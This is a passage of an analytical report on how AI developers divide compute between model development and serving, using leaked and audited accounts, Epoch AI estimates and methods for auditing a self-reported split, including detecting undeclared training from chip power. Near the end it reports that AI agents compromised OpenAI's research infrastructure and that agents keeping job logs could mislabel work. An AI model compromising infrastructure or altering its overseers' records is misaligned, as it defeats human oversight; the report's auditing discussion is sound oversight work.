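| | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
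| Cost of revenue | $2.65 | $7.50 | $6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | $7.81 | $19.18 | $10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 | $5.73 | $0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | $0.91 | $1.57 | $0.04 | 3% |
| Total | $12.48 | $34.0 | $17.2 | 51% |

The Microsoft column comes closest in these accounts to dividing compute by function. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion is most likely the cost of training models. If OpenAI's accountants sort compute by purpose, the figure would also include experiments, evaluation, synthetic data and researchers' agents. The figure exceeds the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend on all research and development compute that year, even though it excludes anything OpenAI paid other suppliers for research.

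If all of the payments under cost of revenue and research were for compute, research took 64% of the two combined. But OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gives revenue-share payments for two quarters of 2024, from an earlier leak, and derives OpenAI's revenue from them at a rate of 20%. At that rate, the payment for 2025 would be about $2.6 billion. If OpenAI booked it under cost of revenue, only about $3.4 billion of the $6.05 billion there was for serving compute, and research's share rises from 64% to 76%. The published figures don't show where OpenAI booked the payment.

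### Where OpenAI put its free users

OpenAI's gross margin was 43% in 2025, up from 28% the year before. Interpreting this margin requires knowing where the company booked the cost of serving free users, and Zitron's figures don't include the accounting policies that would explain this. TechSpot says the rise in cost of revenue likely reflects higher inference costs, but it doesn't separate paid from free use.

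Companies may record the cost of free usage under sales and marketing. In replies to a forum comment by simonw, someone who runs an inference company wrote that this is the usual treatment, because free usage is a cost of acquiring customers. Another commenter had seen other treatments, and suggested that a company could assign part of the cost to research if the usage data was valuable for it. These comments are weak evidence of industry practice and don't show how OpenAI records the cost.

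OpenAI recorded only $527 million of its payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing. Even if all of that was for free users, it was 8% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft under sales and marketing and cost of revenue combined, which seems far too little for a product that most people use without paying. OpenAI probably booked most of the free use that ran on Microsoft's machines somewhere else, and cost of revenue is the obvious place. However, sales and marketing grew about fivefold in a year and includes another $5.2 billion that went to other recipients, some of which may be compute suppliers.

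The 2024 figures suggest that OpenAI recorded some inference outside cost of revenue. In the earlier leak, OpenAI's inference spending was $748 million in the second quarter and $1.005 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's, the total for these three quarters was $2.76 billion, more than the audited cost of revenue for the whole year. The difference could be inference for free users, booked under marketing, or inference for research, such as synthetic data and rollouts.

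The leak could also contain an error, since it doesn't fit other reports well. Press reports had put OpenAI's inference spending for all of 2024 at $1.8 billion, and the leaked figure for just two quarters is nearly as high. Zitron concluded from the leak, as quoted by The Decoder, that inference on Microsoft's cloud consumed all of OpenAI's revenue, but the audited cost of revenue was 72% of revenue in 2024. The leak, the press reports and the audited accounts may cover different costs under the same name.

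The choice greatly affects the gross margin. If the $7.5 billion cost of revenue for 2025 included $2 billion for free users, moving that $2 billion to sales and marketing would raise the gross margin from 43% to 58%. Outside estimates can avoid the problem by counting compute for both free and paying users as inference, as Epoch AI does in its work on OpenAI's costs.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which both listed their shares in 2026 according to SemiAnalysis, have published a breakdown of computing costs that both American companies' figures lack. Their prospectuses group expenses by function and then divide the main lines by nature. They list computing services as a separate item within research and development expense, next to staff costs, and report the computing cost of serving customers under cost of sales.

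This is like publishing both the first and last columns of the fictional company's table. An outsider can calculate the development share of compute spending without guessing how much of the research budget went to salaries. The split is still coarse, because a single item for research computing doesn't distinguish final training runs from experiments, or training from synthetic data generation. It also depends on what each company counts as research. But the two prospectuses show that a developer can disclose this much and still go public.

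### The case for reporting tokens

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct a research project on AI disclosure, want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask for more than accounting line items. They point out that Anthropic's filing doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers, the revenue or cost per token, or how much of its contracted computing capacity is delivered and in use. They want rules like those for oil and gas producers, which the SEC requires to report how much they extract, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel, all using common definitions.

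Strauss and O'Reilly make the proposal mainly so that investors can judge whether the computing capacity will earn a return. They think Anthropic's filing will set a precedent for other AI companies. Investors want some of the same figures. Before the filing, 22V Research (2026) said most investors wanted to know the average price per million tokens and the growth of training costs.

The proposal would also let outsiders calculate the compute split. Suppose Anthropic had reported that it processed 4,000 trillion tokens for customers in the third quarter, at a compute cost of $1.20 per million. Serving customers would have cost $4.8 billion. Subtracting that from the $9.9 billion compute line leaves $5.1 billion, or 51%, for model development, internal use and idle capacity. If the company had also reported that a tenth of its capacity was idle, and that capacity cost the average price, model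 development and internal use would come to about 41%.

The calculation works only if the cost per token covers serving alone. A company could instead divide its entire compute expense by its customers' tokens, which would give $2.47 per million in this example. Multiplying that by the number of tokens would just return the entire $9.9 billion compute expense. Oil companies' production cost covers running the wells but leaves out exploration. A rule for AI companies would need an equally clear boundary between serving and development, which is harder to define than a token.

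Tokens are also less uniform than barrels. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes, according to Sacra. If customers' tokens are 90% reading and 10% writing, the average price is $5.60 per million. If agents that reread long records shift the mix to 98% and 2%, the average falls 23% to $4.32 without any price cut. Discounts for repeated text would lower it further. Companies would have to report reading and writing separately, and probably by model, for the averages to be useful.

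### Why companies might prefer not to report them

A developer has commercial reasons to keep these figures private. An AI company sets its own prices, so a large customer could use a published cost per token to demand a discount. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Oil producers risk less by publishing their costs because the market largely sets their selling price.

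Capacity in use is sensitive because suppliers could use the figure in contract negotiations. Google supplies Anthropic with compute, owns part of it and sells competing models. Knowing that many of Anthropic's chips were idle, or that nearly all were busy, would help Google when the two companies next negotiate a contract. Rivals could also use the development share to judge how heavily a company is betting on its next model.

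These are good arguments against detailed quarterly figures, but they are much weaker against an annual split of the compute line. One figure for serving and one for model development, published months after the end of the year, would reveal little about the cost of any particular model or customer. MiniMax and Z.ai have already disclosed about that much. An annual split would also show how compute is divided more directly than token counts would, although it wouldn't help investors compare prices.

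### What the new US rule will add

A new US accounting rule, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, will require some of this detail, though it doesn't mention compute. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in 2024. It applies to public companies' annual reports for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first follow it in reports published in early 2028. It applies to quarterly reports in financial years that begin after December 15, 2027.

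Companies will have to add a table that breaks down each relevant expense line by type of cost. The required categories include employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets (such as patents) and purchases of inventory. The company groups any other costs into a remainder and describes it in words. Rented compute would normally be part of that remainder. The cost of chips a company owns would appear under depreciation, combined with that of its other equipment.

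The rule would help a good deal with a company that reports by function, as OpenAI does. At the fictional company, it would reveal the $2.0 billion of staff costs within the $7.6 billion of research and development, and the remaining $5.6 billion would equal the research compute. At a real company, the remainder would also include purchased data, software and consultants, so outsiders could treat the remainder plus depreciation as an upper limit on research compute.

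The rule would add much less detail to the accounts of a company that reports compute by nature, because it doesn't require companies to divide an existing line by function. Anthropic could show how much of its compute and infrastructure expense was depreciation, which would help readers follow its move from cloud services to leased equipment. But it could still report serving and model development as one total, unless the SEC asks for more detail when it reviews the filing.

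## Estimating the split from outside

MiniMax and Z.ai publish what they spend on computing for research, but neither their accounts nor those of the larger American companies show how much of it went into the models they released. Outsiders can estimate that part by subtraction:

1. Find the company's total compute spending for a period, from filings or press reports.
2. Separate research and development from serving, using whatever breakdown the company or the press gives.
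3. Estimate the cost of the final training run of each model released.
4. Subtract those runs from the research total. What remains is experiments and all other research.

The first two steps depend on someone having seen the company's accounts. The third requires technical facts about the models, many of which the leading companies keep secret.

### Pricing a final run

If a model's size and training data are public, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the number of operations. Denain and Wu then convert operations into money:

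cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The estimates mostly assume Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They also assume utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then costs about $26 million in the middle of both ranges, $12 million with the highest utilization and lowest price, and $56 million with the lowest utilization and highest price. The cost is therefore quite uncertain even when the operation count is exact.

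Denain and Wu repeat the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they use the same utilization and price for every model, because they think these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Drawing separate values for each model would let the errors partly cancel and make the total look more certain than it is.

For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The midpoints differ by a factor of about three, so cost estimates based on them would too. The discrepancy matters little for a model with a short reinforcement learning stage, but would be important for one like Beam, whose reinforcement learning took more chip-hours than its pretraining.

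### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. The company was making large losses, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion in total. The reported $1.8 billion for inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50%.

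The split is less certain than the total. In a later article, Epoch AI cites a different press account with a figure of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, which would lower research's share from 74% to 68%. The research figure also depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread some of the cost over two years. If OpenAI spread it over three, research and development would come to $6 billion.

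For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the estimate, Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, than about the number of operations. It therefore calculated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
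| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Resulting cost | $130 million | $1,190 million |

The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

The other models add perhaps $90 million, although some of their ranges are even wider. Epoch AI assumed between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and its high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times the low one. It also assumed that turning a base model into a reasoning model such as o1 took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Together, the final runs come to roughly $0.5 billion, or 10% of research and development spending.

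If GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research compute spending went to something other than final training runs. If it cost $200 million, the final runs' share would be 6% and the remainder $4.7 billion. At $750 million, the share would be 17% and the remainder $4.2 billion. We can therefore be fairly confident that most of OpenAI's research compute went to something other than final runs, but not that the figure was 90%.

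The result also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI included models released or announced by the end of March 2025, because a company pays for a model's training some months before release. That added GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If Epoch AI had counted only models released in 2024, the final runs' share would have been about 2%. Including GPT-4.5 was the right choice, since its training probably ran from May to September 2024, but one release can substantially change the share for a single year.

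### What ends up in the remainder

The remainder includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, as well as any basic research, evaluation, researchers' AI agents and idle chips that the company counts under research, so "experiments" is too narrow a label for it.

Synthetic data is the hardest part to classify. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training as part of final runs, but not data generation, even when a released model was trained on the data. Data generation accounted for 17% of Olmo 3's emissions. If it took the same share of OpenAI's research compute, it would have cost $0.85 billion, more than all the final runs, and about 27% of research compute would have gone directly into released models instead of 10%.

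The remainder also includes any estimation errors. If Epoch AI underestimated the cost of training the reasoning models by $100 million, for example because the models' rollouts used chips inefficiently, that $100 million is counted as other research.

Denain and Wu give shares of spending, not operations, and experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do. If OpenAI's final runs reached twice the utilization of its other research, a 10% share of the spending would correspond to about 18% of the operations.

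### MiniMax and Z.ai

In March 2026, Denain and Wu applied the method to the two Chinese companies. The research figures come from the companies' prospectuses, and most of their models are public, so these estimates are based on stronger evidence than those for OpenAI. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
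| Research and development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. If everything else stayed the same, MiniMax's share would be about 13% at the low end of that range and 46% at the high end.

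Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, close to OpenAI's. This figure is too low because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but leaves the cost of its experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute, the share for the company's other models would be 18%.

The totals are also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts MiniMax's spending on research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those months. Unless the two use different definitions, one of them is wrong. If the remaining three months of that year cost $30 million, MiniMax's share would fall to about 19%.

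For Z.ai, the same two analyses imply that spending on research compute rose from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the next six months. That is a surprisingly large increase, though possible for a company preparing to sell shares. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside computing services. If the company also ran experiments on its own machines, the true share of final runs was lower than 12.3%.

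### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier must try many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a company further behind can read about those ideas, study how the leading models behave or train on their outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to look. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore be able to skip many experiments and devote more of their research compute to final runs. A rival that knew everything OpenAI learned in 2024 could in principle have repeated the final runs for a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute.

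MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which would be one way of learning from frontier models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because the difference between its share and OpenAI's is much smaller than the uncertainty in both.

Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and a sample of three companies can't really support a firmer conclusion. Even if being at the frontier made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance that OpenAI had the lowest share. Other differences between the companies could also affect the result. They sell different products, their figures cover different periods, and OpenAI had more than 20 times as much research compute as either of the others.

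Distillation also complicates the comparison. If MiniMax obtained training data from Claude instead of generating it, final training runs would make up a larger share of its research compute, even with the same number of experiments.

The figures are evidence against a strong version of the explanation, in which followers need hardly any experiments. Both Chinese companies still spent more than three quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. Tracking one company for several years as it caught up or fell behind would be more informative than comparing companies, since products and accounting would vary less within one company than between several.

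### Testing the method on Anthropic

Readers can check an outside estimate of Anthropic's total compute against the company's registration statement. Epoch AI based its estimate for 2025 on a December 2025 press report that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, all paid for inference, which brought the total to $6.8 billion.

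The company's accounts list $7.33 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for 2025, according to Reuters' review of the draft filing, cited in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). The estimate was therefore $0.53 billion, or about 7%, too low. Dina adds that the 2025 expense was three times the 2024 figure, which would make the 2024 expense about $2.4 billion, compared with the $2.5 billion the press had reported.

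Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's other costs much less accurately, putting them at $2.9 billion when they were $5.3 billion. It had calculated total expenses from a projected loss that left out depreciation and possibly the cost of paying employees in shares.

There are several possible reasons for the $0.53 billion gap in compute:

- **Late growth.** Sacra gives an expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter, 44% more than in the third. If the December projections assumed growth of only 18%, that would explain the whole gap. But most of the quarter was over by then, and the revenue projection was only about 2% too low, so late growth probably explains only part of it.
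- **Missing uses.** Compute for free users, employees' agents or idle chips may fall outside both the training figure and the cost of revenue.
- **A broader expense line.** "Infrastructure" could include storage, networks and other services that the press reports didn't count as training or inference.

Another possible error would make the gap larger. Epoch AI treated all of the cost of revenue as inference, but Anthropic also paid cloud partners a $360 million share of its revenue in 2025, according to a press report cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the 40% margin already accounts for this payment, inference cost only $2.34 billion, and the gap grows to $0.89 billion.

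The missing compute affects the split as well as the total. In Epoch AI's figures, model development is 60% of compute. Assuming the training figure is correct, development's share of the audited total is 56% if all the missing compute was for serving. If it was all for development, the share is 63% with a gap of $0.53 billion, or 68% with a gap of $0.89 billion.

Anthropic reports compute as a single line, so outsiders can check only the sum of their estimates against its accounts. If the training estimate was $1 billion too high and the inference estimate $1 billion too low, the total would still match the accounts, but development's share would be wrong by about 15 percentage points.

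### The newest estimates

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity that five developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its top speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Is research separate from serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Yes, roughly half each |
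| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | No |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | No, though most 2025 compute spending went to research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | No |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | No |

The main estimate for OpenAI is based on the data center electrical capacity that the company disclosed. A second calculation, from reported cloud spending and chip prices, gives 1.64 million, so the total looks fairly reliable. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. The jump in Anthropic's fourth-quarter expense supports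 the first explanation.

Epoch AI roughly guesses that research at Google DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100 equivalents, which would be about 63% of the median total. Epoch AI considers the evidence weak and doesn't use the guess in its main model.

The even split for OpenAI also deserves some caution. Epoch AI puts total compute spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion, with about $8 billion for research and development. It separately estimates inference at $8.8 billion, based on a reported margin of 33%. The two estimates add up to slightly more than the total, but they are close enough for figures from different reports. Press reports suggest that roughly half of the inference spending served free users.

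But the leaked audited accounts show that OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion under research and development. If all of that bought compute, research took at least 65% of the $16.3 billion, leaving no more than $5.7 billion for serving. Alternatively, both the $10.59 billion and the $8.8 billion could be right, which would make the total at least $19.4 billion and research's share at least 55%. The payments may include things other than compute, so an even split remains possible.

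OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are also hard to compare because cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI counts this compute only in Anthropic's total. It does so because Anthropic pays for the compute and OpenAI doesn't. The excluded compute could equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own capacity, and the included compute makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's.

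| Inference by cloud partners | OpenAI's research share | Anthropic's research share |
|---|---|---|
| As Epoch AI counts it | 50% | 60% |
| Included for both | 40% | 60% |
| Excluded for both | 50% | 67% |

Applying the same rule to both companies widens the difference between them from 10 percentage points to 17 or 20. Epoch AI has changed how it handles the partners' inference. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treated that inference as missing from Anthropic's total and estimated that including it would add about 25%.

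The available figures for 2026 are totals that don't separate research from serving. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, and Anthropic's expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, the year will come to about $28.7 billion. Final training runs are also becoming harder to estimate, because Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of the leading closed models released since early 2025.

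## Checking a split that the organization drew up itself

An organization with good job records can calculate its split far more accurately than outsiders can estimate it. But its managers may prefer a particular result, such as a low share for self-improvement to reassure an overseer. They can often get that result without falsifying any total, because moving a job from one category to another changes the split and leaves the total bill unchanged.

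Suppose the fictional company with the $10 billion bill puts its researchers' AI agents ($0.5 billion) and its synthetic data ($0.7 billion) under serving, because both run on the same machines as customers' requests. Model development's share would fall from 56% to 44%. If the company changed these labels from one year to the next, readers would see a large shift away from research when none had occurred. An engineer could cause this unintentionally by sorting jobs by machine.

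### Five checks

A checker who can see the company's records can compare them with other evidence in five ways. The order matters because a random sample of jobs reveals little if the log omits some of the machines.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match totals to cloud invoices, chip counts and power | Missing machines and double counting | Jobs in the wrong category |
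| 2. Match serving compute to the tokens billed | Research or internal use recorded as serving | Jobs moved between the other categories |
| 3. Trace a random sample of jobs to their outputs | Wrong labels in any category | Rare errors, and labels that are debatable |
| 4. Follow datasets back to the compute that made them | Data generation recorded as something else | Work that produced no training data |
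| 5. Compare definitions across years | Changes in the share that come from new labels | A definition that was misleading in both years |

For the first check, the invoices should come directly from the suppliers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. It reports that these companies already record which hardware each customer requested and how long they used it, and that customers would find these records very hard to alter.

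For machines the company owns, the checker can count chips and read the power meter. The fictional company's 530,000 chips would draw about 530 megawatts if each needed 1 kilowatt, including cooling and networking. If its sites averaged 600 megawatts, the extra 70 megawatts could come from 70,000 chips missing from the account, or each chip could need 13% more power than assumed. The checker can therefore use power readings to detect only large omissions.

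Power is an even rougher guide to how much work the chips did, since it doesn't rise in proportion to their performance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies how much computation an outsider can infer from power draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that a checker can set a much tighter limit on hidden computation by rerunning the work the company declared.

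### Matching serving compute to billed tokens

Suppose a company records 1,000 units of compute as serving, where a unit is a million chip-hours. It billed customers for 9,000 trillion input tokens and 500 trillion output tokens. The checker measures the service and finds that in an hour a chip can process 20 million input tokens or generate 2 million output tokens.

- Reading: 9,000 trillion ÷ 20 million = 450 million chip-hours.
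- Writing: 500 trillion ÷ 2 million = 250 million chip-hours.

The billed tokens account for 700 units. The other 300 could be research, but the checker must first rule out several innocent explanations. The last column shows what the checker might find in the records.

| Explanation | How to test it | Units explained |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Count their tokens in the request log | 130 |
| Spare capacity for busy hours | Sample which serving chips have no requests | 90 |
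| Retries and abandoned answers | Count the requests that failed or that users stopped | 20 |
| None found | | 60 |

If the company used 2,500 units in total and recorded 1,200 of them as model development, its reported development share is 48%. Counting all 300 missing units as research would raise the share to 60%, while counting only the 60 that remain unexplained would raise it to about 50%.

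Even those 60 units may not be research. If the service normally runs at 90% of the speed the checker measured, billed and free tokens need 922 units instead of 830, and the extra 92 more than cover the gap. The checker could also miss real research. If they measured speed by dividing a whole day's tokens by all the chip-hours assigned to the service, the result already includes quiet hours, and subtracting 90 units for spare capacity would count those hours twice.

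Spare capacity can be large for ordinary commercial reasons. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic, which typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. A monthly subscription bill doesn't list tokens, so the checker has to find them in the request log. The checker should count only tokens that outside customers paid for, since a company may also bill its own departments.

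With internal data, this calculation takes little time, and it shows whether the serving jobs deserve a closer look.

### Tracing jobs, datasets and definitions

The checker, not the company, should choose which jobs to sample. Each job's chance of selection should be proportional to its chip-hours, because if every job has an equal chance, the sample will consist mostly of small jobs that hardly affect the split.

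If 5% of chip-hours have the wrong label, a sample of 60 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabeled job. If only 1% do, the checker needs about 300 jobs for the same chance. The checker can also estimate the error from the sample. If 15 of 300 jobs have the wrong label, about 5% of chip-hours do, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

The checker looks at what each job produced and who used the output. A serving job should have sent answers to people outside the company, a synthetic data job should have written a dataset, and a training run should have saved a model. If customers and employees share a service, the checker also has to sample individual requests to it.

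A checker can also follow datasets back from a finished model to the jobs behind it, by listing the model-written data used in training and asking which jobs generated each part. The checker can then use arithmetic to test whether the answer is plausible. If a 300-billion-parameter model wrote 1 trillion tokens of training data, it needed at least 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.7 million chip-hours at 10% utilization of a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the account shows only 400,000 chip-hours of data generation, utilization would have to be above 40%, which is unlikely for generating text. The company either bought some of the data or recorded the rest of the compute elsewhere.

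To compare definitions across years, the checker can sort the same sample of jobs twice, once under each year's rules. If 24 of 300 jobs change category, the new rules moved about 8% of chip-hours. Measuring in chip-hours also keeps the comparison from being affected by the change in reported cost when a company switches from cloud services to leased equipment. The comparison won't show whether employees have gradually come to apply an unchanged rule differently, but tracing a new sample each year might.

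### What cloud records, network traffic and power reveal

All but the first of these checks require records that only the company has. Researchers have also studied whether an outsider can tell training from inference by how the machines behave.

Heim and colleagues expect cloud companies to be able to recognize very large training runs. Such a run uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. In six interviews, cloud companies said they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services. They can't normally see a customer's code or data, so they can't tell which dataset a run used or whether a particular safety test took place.

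In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model a job was running. They warn that results like this may not carry over to real data centers, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator, since a cloud company that classified 10,000 jobs would get 500 wrong.

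Estimating the share of work that is training requires a less accurate classifier than accusing a customer does. If 20% of the work is training and the classifier mislabels 3% of the training and 3% of the other work, its estimate will be 21.8%.

Several tests in 2026 used power or electric current:

- **One chip.** Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the program updates the parameters. Moving data to and from memory limits the speed of this step, so the chip draws less power than during the calculations before it.
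- **A whole data center.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a rhythm. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so a large batch of evaluations could also trigger it.
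- **Comparison with declared work.** Kimpson recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and less than 1% of those with declared inference. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and non-AI work set it off almost continuously.

Kimpson and colleagues also cite a study that identified training with 98.2% accuracy from the chips' own telemetry. Detection is generally harder when an operator tries to disguise its work, and the physical measurements come from single chips or simulations, so these methods aren't yet ready for use at a large AI company.

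Even a perfect detector would sort jobs by operation, while an overseer would ask about their purpose. At the fictional company, final updates and research experiments used 1,400 million of 4,650 million chip-hours, so the detector would classify at most 30% as training. Model development, which includes a good deal of inference, took 53%. The detector also couldn't separate experiments from final runs. Kimpson's method flagged a run that calculated updates and then discarded every one, just as it flagged real training.

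### Why rollouts and synthetic data look like serving

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded a reinforcement learning run. Such runs would be harder to classify because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, they spend most of their time generating rollouts. *Jet-RL* (2026) explains that developers typically generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers. In the system described in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a separate inference service generates the rollouts.

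The type of task doesn't help much either. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) found that agent rollouts read long records and write short outputs, which is consistent with earlier studies of agents that serve users.

Records from the inference service are more informative than power. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares rollouts with ordinary serving and describes several differences that a checker could look for:

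| | Serving | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| When requests arrive | When users send them, often in bursts | When the training program launches them |
| Tasks | Mostly unrelated | The same tasks come up repeatedly |
| Model | Usually stays the same for a long time | Changes repeatedly during the run |

The last difference is probably the most useful, but frequent changes to a model don't prove that a service has no customers. Cursor, for example, updates the model behind its product as often as every five hours.

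Synthetic data is harder to recognize than rollouts, because the teacher model doesn't change and the prompts may never repeat. Network traffic might help, since answers to customers have to leave the data center while training data can stay inside it. But a company may store its training data elsewhere, and neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp measured network traffic in their tests. The best evidence is where the text went, so the checker again has to trace jobs and datasets.

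### When AI systems keep the accounts

In an organization run largely by AI agents, the same systems might launch a job, choose its category and maintain the log, so the label and the evidence for it would come from one source. An agent that misunderstood a rule could mislabel thousands of jobs, and there might be no employee who remembered what they were for.

Job records are most useful when AI agents can't edit them. Cloud invoices, customers' payments and electricity meter readings already come from outside the organization. The scheduler can also keep its own log, which agents can add to but not edit. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which is a good reason to enforce that restriction with access controls rather than instructions. OpenAI did not report that the agents had altered any compute records.

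A similar problem affects measurements of the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control reads a chip's counters, so an outsider can't rely on those readings alone. They propose adding a probe owned by the auditor. This would require physical access to the machines and probably continuous monitoring on site. That is a lot to ask for an annual account, but it is more reasonable if no one at the organization can vouch for the records.

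Some parts of the check would be easier when agents launch the jobs. Agents can record why they launched each one, which few researchers do, and a checker can compare that explanation with the job's output. A random sample of 300 works about as well for 10 million jobs as for 10,000. People outside the organization should choose the sample, and if they use a model to help examine it, it should not be the one that assigned the labels.

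### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has shown how much internal data a company may be willing to share. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but received free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze data.

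*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

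Of the compute data METR saw, Lorica and Bot Mutiny mention only training compute, not a breakdown by category. METR was measuring the pace of progress rather than auditing an account, but a breakdown would have been relevant to its conclusions. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. How much this rules out depends on what the training compute figure covers. If it excludes experiments, for example, a company could speed up its progress by running many more of them while its training compute grew at the usual rate.

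METR's terms would suit a check of the compute split quite well. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. Under similar terms, a checker of the split could publish the corrected share and the size of any unexplained gap, while keeping private the number of tokens each chip can process, which competitors would like to know.

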